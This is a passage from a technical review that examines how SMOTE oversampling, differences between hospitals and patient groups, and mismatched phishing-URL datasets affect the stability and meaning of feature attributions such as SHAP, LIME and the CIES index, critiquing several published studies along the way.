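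The new cases can change the correlations between features. Suppose two features are unrelated within each class, but both average one standard deviation higher among defaulters. Their correlation is about 0.05 when 6% of borrowers default and 0.20 when half do. Any method that changes the class shares has this effect. SMOTE can also strengthen a correlation within the minority class, because points on a line between two neighbours scatter less around a trend than the neighbours do. For example, if the original correlation is 0.8, and neighbours are close together along the trend but vary freely across it, the synthetic cases have a correlation of about 0.86.

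*Class imbalance in multi-resident activity recognition* (Singh, Merdivan and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 study by Patil and colleagues, which found that the same features stayed important for detecting fraud after oversampling and concluded that oversampling doesn't change correlations. That doesn't follow, since a feature can stay important while its correlation with another feature changes.

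SMOTE can also blur the boundary between the classes because, as Singh and colleagues point out, it ignores the majority class when it places new cases. If a borrower with debts of 53% repaid a 31-month loan, the synthetic defaulter in the example would closely resemble him, and the model might learn to treat people like him as risky.

Predicted probabilities rise too, as they do with undersampling, but the correction formula for undersampling doesn't strictly apply to SMOTE.

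### A score for small changes

*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) proposes the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES). The index measures how much an explanation changes when ordinary business noise, such as rounding errors, alters the case but the model stays fixed.

To compute it, they make $K$ altered copies of a case. Each numerical value $x_j$ gets random, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon|x_j|$, or $\varepsilon$ if the value is zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, an income of 4,000 typically changes by about 120. Categories such as the purpose of a loan stay the same. They then compute the attributions $\phi$ for the original $x$ and for each copy $x'_k$:

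$$\mathrm{CIES}(x)=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right)$$

The weight $w_j$ depends on the feature's rank in the original explanation. The top feature counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third and so on, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. A score of 1 means the attributions didn't change, and a score of 0 means the average change was at least as large as the explanation.

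With three features, the weights are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Take an applicant and two altered copies:

| | Debt | Loan length | Savings | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.10 | – |
| Copy 1 | +0.27 | +0.22 | −0.10 | 0.022 |
| Copy 2 | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0.082 |

The weighted size of the original explanation is 0.236 and the average change is 0.052, so the CIES is 1 − 0.052/0.236, or 0.78.

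The top two features swap ranks in the second copy, which would score 0.65 by itself. An explanation would also score 0.65 if every attribution shrank by 35% and the order stayed the same. If debt and loan length had started at 0.21 and 0.20, swapping ranks would have lowered the score only to 0.96. A high CIES therefore doesn't guarantee that an applicant's main reason for refusal stays the same.

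The noise is also less realistic than it sounds. The published algorithm rescales the features before adding it. If the rescaling centres each feature on zero, as the standard method does, nearly average incomes get almost no noise and extreme incomes get the most.

### Stability with and without SMOTE

Văduva and colleagues used three datasets: 7,043 telecom customers who might cancel, the 1,000 German credit applicants, and 1,470 records from IBM about employees who might quit. They trained four types of tree-based model on each dataset, with and without SMOTE. For each of the 24 configurations, they explained 100 random test cases and 20 altered copies of each case. They used an exact version of SHAP for trees, so the explainer added no sampling noise.

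The table shows the average CIES without SMOTE, then with it. The third column is calculated from the class shares, assuming that SMOTE made the classes equal, and is not a published figure.

| Dataset | Minority share | Synthetic share of minority training cases | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 26.5% | 64% | 0.954 → 0.955 | 0.848 → 0.858 | 0.879 → 0.821 | 0.903 → 0.870 |
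| German credit | 30% | 57% | 0.973 → 0.959 | 0.894 → 0.910 | 0.930 → 0.905 | 0.969 → 0.956 |
| Employee attrition | 16.1% | 81% | 0.936 → 0.772 | 0.808 → 0.761 | 0.936 → 0.700 | 0.961 → 0.867 |

SMOTE lowered the score in nine of the twelve pairs. It raised the other three, two of them for XGBoost, by at most 0.016. The average drop was 0.009 for German credit, 0.020 for churn and 0.135 for attrition, and the share of synthetic cases increases in the same order. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways, but it makes sense that SMOTE would have more effect when it supplies most of the minority class.

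Some employees' scores were much worse than the average. With SMOTE, the individual scores for LightGBM on the attrition data ranged from 0 to 0.89. But the model was better at finding people who quit. Its F1 score, which combines the share of quitters it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, rose from 0.375 to 0.448. The random forest's F1 score rose from 0.172 to 0.333.

The small differences in the table may be noise, because the paper gives slightly different values for the same configurations in different places. For example, the drop for CatBoost on churn is 0.033 in one table and 0.010 in another. The drop for LightGBM on attrition is large everywhere, between 0.210 and 0.241. The confidence intervals account for the choice of 100 test cases but not for variation between retrained models. The score of 0.772 for random forests on attrition with SMOTE contradicts the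 claim in the paper's conclusion that they score at least 0.87 in every configuration.

The paper reports p-values below 0.01 in all 24 configurations. These come from comparing CIES with a version of the index that weights all features equally, using the same model and cases, so they aren't evidence about the effect of SMOTE. CIES was higher every time, which means its weighting makes the index more lenient. A significant difference between the two indices doesn't show that either is better.

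SMOTE may also have changed the reference data. The published algorithm gives the SHAP software a model but no reference sample, so the software would normally use the training data recorded in the trees. With SMOTE, that data would be balanced and partly synthetic. The experiment can't separate the effect of this change from the effect of the change in the model.

### Does the index only measure smoothness?

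If a model's predictions barely change under noise, its attributions will probably be stable too. CIES might therefore measure only how smooth the model is. To check this, Văduva and colleagues compared each case's CIES with the stability of its predicted probability.

| Model | Rank correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.72 | about 52% |
| XGBoost | 0.44 | about 20% |
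| CatBoost | 0.38 | about 15% |
| LightGBM | 0.33 | about 11% |

They conclude that CIES partly measures smoothness for random forests but mostly measures something else for the other three models. This is plausible, because attributions can move from one feature to another while the prediction stays the same.

But the difference could also come partly from the scale of the attributions. By default, the SHAP software explains probabilities for random forests and log-odds for boosted models such as the other three. A rise in log-odds from 5 to 6 noticeably changes attributions on the log-odds scale, but it raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998. The correlations are also averages over models with and without SMOTE, so they don't show whether SMOTE lowered the scores by making the models less smooth.

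### Ratings that no employee gives

Another possible cause, which the paper doesn't test, is that SMOTE creates values that don't exist in real data. The attrition dataset includes satisfaction ratings from 1 to 4, and without SMOTE they are all whole numbers. Tree software typically places its splits halfway between neighbouring values, for example at 3.5, so noise that turns a rating of 3 into 3.09 doesn't cross a split and changes nothing.

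SMOTE gives some synthetic quitters fractional ratings, such as 3.2. Real cases have only whole-number ratings, and all the synthetic cases are quitters, so a tree can reduce its training error by splitting just above 3 and treating slightly higher ratings as a sign of quitting. The change from 3 to 3.09 may now cross a split and alter the explanation.

A test of different noise levels fits this account. For LightGBM on the churn data with SMOTE, CIES was 0.882 at 1% noise and 0.761 at 10%. Ten times the noise only about doubled the gap from a score of 1, from 0.118 to 0.239. If splits were spread evenly around the real values, 1% noise should have crossed far fewer of them. But the researchers ran this test only with SMOTE, so we can't tell from it whether SMOTE caused the pattern.

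If this is the cause, CIES overstates the harm to real employees, because nobody gives a rating of 3.09. Rounding the altered ratings to whole numbers and computing the scores again would test this.

### Realistic neighbours for frost days

Random noise can also create unrealistic combinations, such as a temperature and a humidity that never occur together. This matters more for a rare class if its cases occupy a small region of the data, since noise can more easily push them out of that region.

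Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) used more realistic neighbours to test explanations of a rare class in *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*. Their neural network predicts damaging frost in Polish municipalities from eight weather variables. The outcomes come from insurance records, and only 1% of the daily records are frost events. The network's F1 score for frost was 0.51 on the test data, which contained about 300 frost events.

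They first sorted the validation data into clusters of about ten records and took the most central record of each, its medoid. For each test record, they found the matching cluster and picked one of the five medoids nearest to that cluster's own. They then moved each of the record's values a small part of the way towards that medoid:

$$\tilde x_j=(1-\bar\lambda)\,x_j+\bar\lambda\,x^{M}_j$$

The researchers made 100 neighbours of each frost record by moving its values towards those of a medoid, and discarded any neighbour that changed the predicted class. This is the same kind of interpolation as in SMOTE, but the step $\bar\lambda$ averages only 5% of the distance to the medoid. For example, a temperature of −1°C would become about −0.8°C if the medoid's were 3°C. The researchers used the new records to test the model rather than train it.

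They compared the original explanation with its neighbours' explanations using two measures, robustness and consistency. Robustness is the average rank correlation between the original explanation and each neighbour's. Consistency is the rank correlation between the original explanation and a weighted average of the neighbours' explanations, in which closer neighbours count more.

The explanations came from three methods that trace a network's output back through its layers (Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Layerwise Relevance Propagation) and from a weighted combination of the three.

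| Method | Robustness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 89.3% | 97.6% |
| DeepLIFT | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Layerwise Relevance Propagation | 76.8% | 89.9% |
| Combination | 79.0% | 89.2% |

With eight features, swapping two adjacent features in the ranking lowers the rank correlation to 97.6%. DeepLIFT's average robustness therefore corresponds to about one such swap per neighbour. That is quite stable, though the swap could involve the top two features.

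The consistency scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because averaging cancels out many of the differences between neighbours and the closest neighbours get the most weight. Discarding neighbours whose predicted class changed presumably also raised both scores a little, although the researchers had chosen the step so that at least 95% would keep their class.

Vascotto and colleagues also tried adding plain random noise. In their plots for Integrated Gradients, the noise affected robustness more for frost events than for other days. An explanation of a rare case can therefore look unstable because the test changes the case into an unrealistic one. In the SMOTE experiment, by contrast, all the neighbours were generated with random noise, and only about 16 of the 100 attrition test cases would have been employees who quit.

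The frost study doesn't test whether rarity makes explanations less stable, because the share of frost events never changes. It also doesn't use SMOTE, SHAP or LIME. The neighbours it uses may not be fully realistic, since most of the medoids are presumably frost-free days.

### Copying real cases instead

Dube and Verster had earlier oversampled by duplicating real minority cases, which creates no fractional values. Besides the fraud data, they used records of 10,000 bank customers and raised the share who left from 20% to 50%. The SHAP ranking of features changed between 20% and 40%, then stayed the same. The partial dependence curves kept their shape but moved upwards. Dube and Verster based these findings on plots and didn't alter individual cases to test for stability.

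The predictions for individual cases changed greatly. One transaction had a 3.5% probability of fraud when 1% of the training data was fraud, and 97% when 15% was. By Bayes' rule, the change in prevalence would only have raised 3.5% to about 36%. Memorisation could explain the rest of the increase, because each fraud record appeared about 15 times on average and a random forest can fit such a record almost exactly. The researchers also duplicated the records before splitting the data into training and test sets, so copies of the same fraud could end up in both. This makes their reported accuracy gains unreliable as well.

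### Should anyone rebalance for the sake of explanations?

Applied researchers disagree about whether to explain models trained with SMOTE. In *Interpretable prediction of neonatal mortality and its key predictors using machine learning*, Bitew, Assabie and Tegegne (2026) left such models out of their SHAP analysis. They argued that synthetic cases could distort the data and bias the SHAP values, but didn't test this. Their Ethiopian survey data covered 40,680 births, with 1,781 deaths in the first month. They had already discarded most of the survivors to leave two for every death, so the models they did explain were trained on data in which a third of the newborns died.

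Leaving out SMOTE did little harm. In cross-validation, a LightGBM model that gave more weight to deaths detected 87.2% of them. The tree ensembles trained with SMOTENC, a version of SMOTE that handles categories, detected between 84.2% and 85.2%.

In *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*, Yin, Lu and Mei (2026) defend SMOTE. They trained a neural network on 1,676 artificial staff records derived from the IBM data, in which 12% of employees leave. SMOTE, two of its variants and class weighting all produced similar rankings of the top 20 features, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. But the comparison doesn't include a network trained without correcting for the imbalance. The rankings are also averages over many employees, not explanations of single cases.

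Yin and colleagues also argue that the network didn't memorise synthetic patterns, but their results give some reason for doubt. According to their training protocol, the validation records came from the balanced data, so some were blends of records the network had trained on. The network's AUC was close to 1.00 on the validation records but only 0.891 on real test records. They acknowledge that a network trained with SMOTE gives probabilities that no longer match the real share of leavers, so they measure calibration on the original test data. This can reveal such errors but not correct them.

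This evidence doesn't support using SMOTE to make explanations more stable. In the only direct comparison, SMOTE improved stability slightly in three results and reduced it in nine, with the largest losses on the dataset with the rarest outcome. That comparison covers three datasets and mostly majority cases, so it doesn't show that SMOTE is generally harmful. A better test would retrain each model many times with and without SMOTE and explain only minority cases, using realistic neighbours. SMOTE also seems unlikely to fix the instability across retraining in the credit experiments. That instability probably came largely from having few defaults, and SMOTE only recombines the defaults the lender already has.

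A lender may still want to rebalance to catch more defaults. Class weighting often does about as well without adding synthetic cases, although none of these studies shows that it makes explanations more stable. Another option is to lower the threshold at which the model raises a warning, which doesn't change the model or its attributions. When Yin and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.5 to about 0.32, their network identified 82.5% of the leavers instead of 57.5%, while the share of stayers it correctly classified fell from 95% to 86%.

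## Hospitals and patient groups: one task, different populations

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed the data on purpose. Hospitals that predict the same illness already differ in which patients they treat, what they record about them, and sometimes how a test result relates to the disease. Any of these differences could explain why an attribution changes from one hospital to the next.

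### One kidney model in six health systems

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, trained and tested a boosted-tree model on 153,821 hospital stays at one American health system. The model predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. They then ran it on records from five other health systems, each with 19,542 to 100,819 stays, and refitted it on each system's own data.

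For moderate-to-severe injury, which occurred in 2.1% of stays at the training site, the AUC was 0.81 on later patients from that site and between 0.68 and 0.80 elsewhere. Refitting generally helped, for example raising the AUC for injury of any severity at Site 5 from 0.71 to 0.83.

The refitted models also relied on different features. Song and colleagues ranked features by gain, which is the improvement in AUC from a model's splits on that feature. They used SHAP values to plot each feature's effect.

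| Feature | How the sites differed |
|---|---|
| Vancomycin, an antibiotic | The second most important feature at the training site, under a drug code that none of the other five sites used |
| Blood glucose | Important at only one or two sites, which used different codes for it |
| Age | No significant link with moderate-to-severe injury at Site 3; elsewhere, the risk did not rise with age |
| Haemoglobin | Opposite effects at Sites 1 and 4, no significant effect at the other four |

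The paper is inconsistent about the effect of haemoglobin. In the results section, the effect is negative at Site 1, the training site, and positive at Site 4, but the discussion reverses the two. The results section's version better fits the paper's explanation that patients with moderate-to-severe injury had higher haemoglobin at Site 4 than at Site 1.

The rankings probably exaggerate how much the sites differ. Serum glucose and glucose from a test strip measure nearly the same thing, but they count as two features. Site 5 also had only 620 stays with moderate-to-severe injury, compared with 3,216 at the training site, and the credit experiments suggest that attributions vary more when there are fewer positive cases. The comparison has only one ranking per site, so it can't show how much rankings would differ between two samples from the same hospital.

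### Four causes of a changed attribution

People aged 66 or over account for 60% of stays at Site 6 but only 21% at Site 5. A 70-year-old is older than most patients at Site 5 but fairly typical at Site 6. If each hospital uses its own patients as reference data, the same model can give that patient's age a different SHAP value at each hospital, and both values are correct.

Feature attributions also depend on who gets admitted. Song and colleagues found that younger patients with moderate-to-severe kidney injury had often come to hospital for different reasons, such as diseases of the white blood cells. A model that predicts lower risk at older ages can therefore be correct for inpatients but wrong about how ageing affects the kidneys.

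At the training site, exposure to vancomycin raised the odds of moderate-to-severe injury by a factor of about 1.8. The other five sites record the drug differently, so the model receives no information under that drug code. With local reference data, vancomycin's SHAP value at those sites is zero for everyone, including patients who are taking it. The zero is correct for the model, but a doctor would be wrong to take it as a sign that the drug is safe.

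The link between a feature and the outcome can differ between hospitals. If Sites 1 and 4 each have their own model, opposite attributions for haemoglobin correctly describe what each model learned. If Site 4 uses Site 1's model instead, the attributions still correctly describe that model, but the model is wrong about Site 4's patients.

It isn't clear why the link differs. Moderate-to-severe cases at Site 4 had higher haemoglobin, but this mostly describes the link again without explaining it. Different laboratory equipment seems unlikely to be the whole reason, because it should have affected mild cases too, and Song and colleagues found no significant difference in mild cases.

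**Missing variables.** Having had a chest X-ray multiplied the odds of kidney injury by about 1.3. Song and colleagues suggest that X-rays indicate how ill a patient is, since patients who had one were more likely to be in intensive care or on a ventilator. Their data didn't include heart rate or oxygen saturation, which might have captured some of that severity directly.

In a linear model with weights $w_1$ for the X-ray and $w_2$ for severity, leaving out severity changes the X-ray's weight to

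$$w_1+w_2\,b$$

where $b$ is the average difference in severity between patients with and without an X-ray. A hospital that X-rays nearly everyone may have a smaller $b$ than one that X-rays only its sickest patients. The X-ray then gets a different attribution at each hospital, even if $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the same. Both attributions are correct for their models, but neither measures the effect of an X-ray.

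These causes are hard to separate. Song and colleagues developed a measure of how far apart two sites' feature distributions are, with a heavy penalty for missing features. Its correlation with the loss of AUC was as high as 0.95, which suggests that differences in patients and recording mattered a lot. But the correlation comes from only a few sites, and the researchers chose the number of features that gave the highest correlation. The measure also doesn't use outcomes, so it can't detect a reversed link like the one for haemoglobin.

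In *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2021) tried to divide the loss of performance among known causes. They trained models to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from three American hospitals and tested each model at the other two. They then resampled the outside hospital's images to match those from the hospital where the model was trained on age, sex, other diseases, image shape and the angle of the X-ray.

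Matching explained 27% of the performance gaps on average and 60% at most. Age and sex explained almost nothing. The unexplained part of the gaps could come from unmeasured differences between patients, different links or labelling errors. The study concerns accuracy rather than attributions, but it suggests that a hospital can't assume its usual patient statistics will explain why a model behaves differently there.

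### When two hospitals pull in opposite directions

Suppose haemoglobin has the same average, 12, and the same spread at two hospitals of equal size. Each unit below 12 adds 0.4 to a patient's risk score at Hospital A and subtracts 0.4 at Hospital B. A linear model trained on both hospitals' data, with no feature identifying the hospital, gives haemoglobin a weight of zero.

A patient with haemoglobin of 9 then gets these attributions:

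| Model | Reference data | Haemoglobin, at A | Haemoglobin, at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each hospital | Own hospital | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Pooled, hospital unknown | Both hospitals | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled, hospital known | Both hospitals | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Pooled, hospital known | Own hospital | +1.2 | −1.2 |

The zeros in the second row correctly describe the pooled model, which doesn't use haemoglobin, but they don't describe haemoglobin's effect at either hospital. If 55% of the patients came from Hospital A, the pooled model's weight would be −0.04 and the attribution +0.12, which is a tenth of the effect at A and has the wrong sign for B.

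In the third row, the model predicts correctly for both hospitals, but SHAP splits the effect between haemoglobin and the hospital because neither changes the prediction without the other. In the last row, all the reference patients come from the patient's own hospital, so SHAP assigns the full effect to haemoglobin.

A flexible model might still infer the hospital when its name is left out of the data. In the kidney study, each of the six sites used a different set of codes for vancomycin, so a tree model trained on the pooled data could often identify where a patient was treated. SHAP might then attribute to a drug code part of an effect that depends on haemoglobin and the hospital.

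Averaging the two hospitals' separate attributions has the same problem as pooling, since +1.2 and −1.2 average to zero. Averaging their absolute values would keep haemoglobin near the top of a ranking but hide that its effect reverses between hospitals.

### Hospitals that record different variables

Averaging can give the wrong answer even if a feature has the same effect everywhere. In *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) consider several sites that each lack a different group of features. They estimate how important each feature is to a model's accuracy across a whole population, so their Shapley values don't explain individual predictions. The value of a set of features is the negative of the model's expected error when only those features are known.

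Li and colleagues object that averaging the sites' values ignores differences between their populations. In an accurate linear model with independent features and squared error, a feature's importance is its squared weight times its variance. Suppose age has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10 years at each of two equally large hospitals, but the mean age is 40 at one and 70 at the other. The importance of age is 1 at each hospital, so the average importance is also 1. Across all the patients together, its importance is 3.25, because the variance rises from 100 to 325 when it includes the difference in mean age between the hospitals.

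Filling in missing values can also make a feature seem less important than it is. If a hospital doesn't record weight and someone gives every patient there the average weight, the filled-in values can't improve predictions at that hospital because they are all the same.

The researchers' method, FUSHAP, avoids filling anything in. It needs one site with complete records, a larger sample of complete records without outcomes to define the target population, and other sites with outcomes but incomplete features. It has four steps:

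1. Estimate the importances from the complete site, reweighting its records to resemble the target population.
2. Calculate how far each of those records pulls the estimate up or down, and train a regression to predict this pull from the outcome and the features that another site records.
3. Compare the average predicted pull at the two sites, and exclude the other site if the difference is too large to be chance.
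4. Use the remaining differences to correct the first estimate.

The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\phi=\tilde\phi+\sum_r \delta_r\,\bigl(\bar\tau_r^{\,\text{site } r}-\bar\tau_r^{\,\text{complete}}\bigr)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the first estimate, the two $\bar\tau_r$ are the average predicted pulls, and $\delta_r$ is a weight chosen to minimise the variance. If the complete site happens to include too many patients who make age look important, the larger sites will show a lower average pull, and the correction lowers the importance of age.

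The researchers tested this on simulated data, air quality records from Beijing and patient records from American Alzheimer's centres. They deliberately removed features from the other sites' data so they could compare each estimate with a reference value. The table shows the mean squared error with 300 complete records. Errors are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Simulated, linear | Simulated, complex | Air quality, linear (×10⁻³) | Alzheimer's, neural network |
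|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete site only | 0.175 | 0.061 | 42.7 | 7.07 |
| Complete site, reweighted | 0.092 | 0.025 | 20.9 | – |
| Fill in with averages, then pool | 0.118 | 0.062 | 12.1 | 21.53 |
| Fill in, then average the sites' values | 0.119 | 0.062 | 11.8 | 21.59 |
| FUSHAP | 0.052 | 0.020 | 5.8 | 1.79 |

FUSHAP has the lowest error in every column. Some of its advantage comes from the reweighting in the first step. In the complex simulation, its error is about two-thirds lower than the complete site's, but only a fifth lower than the reweighted site's.

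Averaging the sites' values gave almost the same errors as pooling their records. Both methods filled in the missing features first, so the filling-in is a more likely cause of the errors than the averaging. The Alzheimer's "sites" were parts of one pool of patients, not real clinics, so they can't show what happens when clinics differ. In the linear simulation, averaging ranked the features slightly better than FUSHAP did (rank correlation of 0.99 against 0.98), but in the complex one it did worse (0.86 against 0.94).

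Li and colleagues also tested the exclusion step on a simulated site where some features had different effects on the outcome. The test excluded the site 82% of the time when the weights differed by 0.25, and every time when they differed by 0.5 or more. It wrongly excluded matching sites about 4% of the time. Excluding a mismatched site protects the estimate for the target population, but if that site were a hospital where haemoglobin has the opposite effect, its patients would need their own analysis.

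### Groups within one dataset

The same problems can occur when different groups of people share a dataset. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations match a model equally well for each group. For LIME, they checked how often its simple linear model made the same yes-or-no prediction as the original model. The table shows the average difference in agreement between groups, in percentage points.

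| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Men and women | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Men and women | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 |

LIME's linear model can imitate logistic regression more easily than a neural network, which probably explains why the gaps are smaller there.

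The group with the worst explanations isn't always the minority. For the neural network that predicts income, explanation quality for one group is 6.9 points below the overall average and 20.6 points below the other group. Both gaps are possible only if the group with worse explanations makes up about two thirds of the people tested, as men do in this dataset.

SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, but this doesn't show that its explanations are equally good for everyone. SHAP values and the base value always add up to the prediction, so SHAP passes this test even if it divides the credit badly among the features. When Balagopalan and colleagues used only some of the features, gaps appeared for SHAP too.

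Balancing the groups in the original model's training data didn't remove the gaps. A more robust version of LIME, which gives extra weight to the points it first gets wrong, reduced them for the neural networks on three of the four datasets. On the bar exam dataset, training a fairer neural network cut the gap for another explanation method, a small decision tree, from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But the fairer network predicted that more than 99% of students would pass, so there was little variation in its predictions to explain.

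Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), looked for the causes of such gaps. They simulated two groups and changed one property of the data at a time, then measured how well LIME matched logistic regressions and neural networks. The largest gaps they found were:

| Property changed | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|
| A feature affects the outcome differently in each group (concept shift) | 27.6 points |
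| The training data leave out part of one group's range (covariate shift) | 4.5 points |
| One group makes up less of the training data | 1.6 points |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |

In these simulations, a group's small size mattered much less than a different link between feature and outcome. The 27.6-point gap is an extreme case, in which a feature's weight is 0.5 in one group and −1.5 in the other. It occurred for a neural network that didn't receive group membership as an input. With that input, the gap was 5.9 points.

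For a logistic regression without group as an input, the gap in the same setting was only 0.04 points. Like the pooled hospital model, this model has a single weight for the feature, so it can't be right for both groups. LIME could still approximate it almost perfectly for everyone. A small gap therefore means the explanations match the model equally well for both groups, even if the model is wrong for one of them.

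In the income data, which come from the US census, the researchers found some evidence that working hours are linked to income differently for men and women. With equal numbers of each in the training data, the gaps were between 4.6 and 7.8 points. They regard this as consistent with their simulations of concept shift, and say the same of their results for missing features. But there is no version of the census data in which the link is the same for both sexes, so the size of the gap alone can't show that the different links caused it.

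The results for covariate shift were less consistent. In the simulations, gaps shrank as the training data covered more of the disadvantaged group's range. In the census data, the gap for a neural network with sex as an input grew from 0.5 to 2.9 points as the training data covered more of men's working hours.

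## Phishing detection: the same features in different collections

A phishing website imitates a bank or another trusted service to steal people's passwords. Models that detect such sites often rely on features of the web address, such as its length, its number of slashes and whether Google lists it. The people who build a phishing dataset combine a list of known phishing addresses with a separate list of harmless ones, and their choices can affect what a model learns.

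Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom (2024), in *Can Features for Phishing URL Detection Be Trusted Across Diverse Datasets?*, compared two public collections of web addresses. The larger is Vrbančič's *Phishing Websites Dataset* (2020), with 58,000 harmless and 30,647 phishing addresses. The other comes from the data-sharing site Kaggle and has 9,716 harmless and 9,715 phishing addresses. They compared the feature definitions by hand and found 20 features in both collections. Most are counts of a character, such as dots, slashes or question marks. The rest include the length of the address and of its domain name, the number of redirects, and whether Google lists the page.

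### Accuracy within and across collections

Mia and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 70% of each collection and tested them on the other 30%. They balanced the 2020 training data with SMOTE, and by their counts 47% of the phishing cases in the balanced data were synthetic. They trained a merged model on the Kaggle training data plus 6,800 addresses of each class from the 2020 training data.

| Training data | Test data | Features | Accuracy |
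|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2020 | All 98 usable | 97.1% |
| Kaggle | Kaggle | All 79 usable | 99.0% |
| 2020 | 2020 | 20 shared | 92% |
| Kaggle | Kaggle | 20 shared | 93% |
| 2020 | Kaggle | 20 shared | 51% |
| Kaggle | 2020 | 20 shared | 59% |
| Merged | 2020 | 20 shared | 91% |
| Merged | Kaggle | 20 shared | 92% |

Using the shared features, each model correctly classified more than 90% of the addresses from its own collection but did little better than chance on the other collection. The 2020 model's F1 score on the Kaggle data was 36%. If that score is the average over the two classes, a model that gave every address the same label would score 33%, so the 2020 model apparently gave nearly every address the same label.

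Judging by the SHAP values, the 2020 model seems to have labelled almost every Kaggle address as phishing, and the Kaggle model seems to have labelled most 2020 addresses as harmless. For the 2020 model's test on the Kaggle data, the average SHAP values that Mia and colleagues list add up to about +5.75 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a 50% probability of phishing to 99.7%. For the Kaggle model's test on the 2020 data, they add up to about −2.2, which would lower a 50% probability to 10%.

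### Features that changed rank or direction

In the models with all features, the Google listing ranked fourth for the Kaggle data but wasn't among the top 30 for the 2020 data. In the models with only shared features, domain length ranked first for Kaggle and fourth for 2020. Mia and colleagues also plotted which values of each feature raised the predicted risk.

| Feature | Values that raise the risk, 2020 | Values that raise the risk, Kaggle |
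|---|---|---|
| Google listing | Low | High |
| Domain length | Low | High |
| Question marks | Low | High |
| Slashes, percent signs, @ signs | High | High |
| Dots, hyphens, redirects | Low | Low |

(One passage gives the directions for domain length and question marks the other way round, but the two collections disagree in either version.)

The paper also treats the sign of a feature's average SHAP value as the direction of its effect. In the models with all features, the average for slashes was +0.07 in the 2020 data and −0.07 in the Kaggle data, but this is much weaker evidence of a reversal. In a linear model, SHAP values depend on the distance from the reference mean. The average is therefore close to zero, however important the feature is, when the explained cases and the reference data come from the same collection and have the same class shares. Its sign may then depend on small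 differences between the two samples.

The averages are more informative when the model and the test data come from different collections, because a feature's mean can then really differ between the explained cases and the reference data. The average for address length was +2.08 when the 2020 model classified Kaggle addresses and +0.52 when the Kaggle model classified 2020 addresses. The averages for the Google listing were −0.96 and −2.57, respectively.

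The Google reversal may be only a difference in coding. The documentation of the 2020 data, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *phishing-dataset*, defines the feature as a check of whether Google has indexed the address, so a 1 presumably means yes. The Kaggle collection's feature names closely match those in the benchmark from Hannousse and Yahiouche's *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection* (2020). A student's analysis of that benchmark, Ben-Aroch's *Web Page Phishing Detection* (2026), found that the Google feature had a high value for 88.8% of phishing sites and 17.1% of legitimate ones, which suggests that a 1 means "not indexed". If the Kaggle collection uses the same coding, both models may have learned to associate unindexed sites with phishing.

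This would also fit the average of −2.57. If most addresses in the 2020 data have a 0, the Kaggle model would treat those addresses as listed by Google and therefore probably harmless.

### How a collection can mark its addresses

A feature can become a marker because of where the harmless addresses came from. Hannousse and Yahiouche warn that Alexa's list of popular websites, a common source, contains only bare domains, without the paths that lead to individual pages. If the phishing addresses include paths, a model can separate the classes by counting slashes, but it would then misclassify harmless addresses that have paths. Hannousse and Yahiouche avoided this by starting from Alexa's list and collecting up to 12 addresses from each site.

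Hacettepe University's *Phish360* also warns of a bias in datasets that mostly use home pages as legitimate examples. *LegitPhish Dataset* takes its legitimate addresses from sources such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, so a model trained on it might learn to recognise the addresses of encyclopedia articles and forum threads.

The age of a collection matters because attackers change their methods. Hannousse and Yahiouche say that only authentic sites used to have SSL encryption, and they cite a report that 78% of phishing sites used it. Yet their feature list still counts an encrypted connection as a sign of a legitimate site. *Phishing Dataset for Machine Learning* contains pages from 2015 and 2017, while the phishing addresses in *URL-Phish* (2026) date from November 2024 to September 2025. A model could learn opposite rules about encryption from two such collections, and each rule could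 be accurate for its period.

Label coding and class shares can differ too. *LegitPhish Dataset* uses 1 for legitimate and 0 for phishing, the reverse of the 2020 collection, so merging the two without recoding would give the model contradictory labels. Phishing addresses make up 14% of *URL-Phish* but half of the Kaggle collection, so if those two were merged, any feature that identified the source would help predict the class.

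Comparing averages can miss such markers. Mia and colleagues found similar averages for most shared features. But when they tested the 2020 model on Kaggle addresses, the feature with the largest average SHAP value (+2.46) was one that records whether the address's parameters contain an ending such as ".com". Perhaps one collection uses −1 for addresses without parameters and the other uses 0. The averages would differ by at most 1, but a tree that split at −0.5 would separate the two codes.

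### What a merged model can learn

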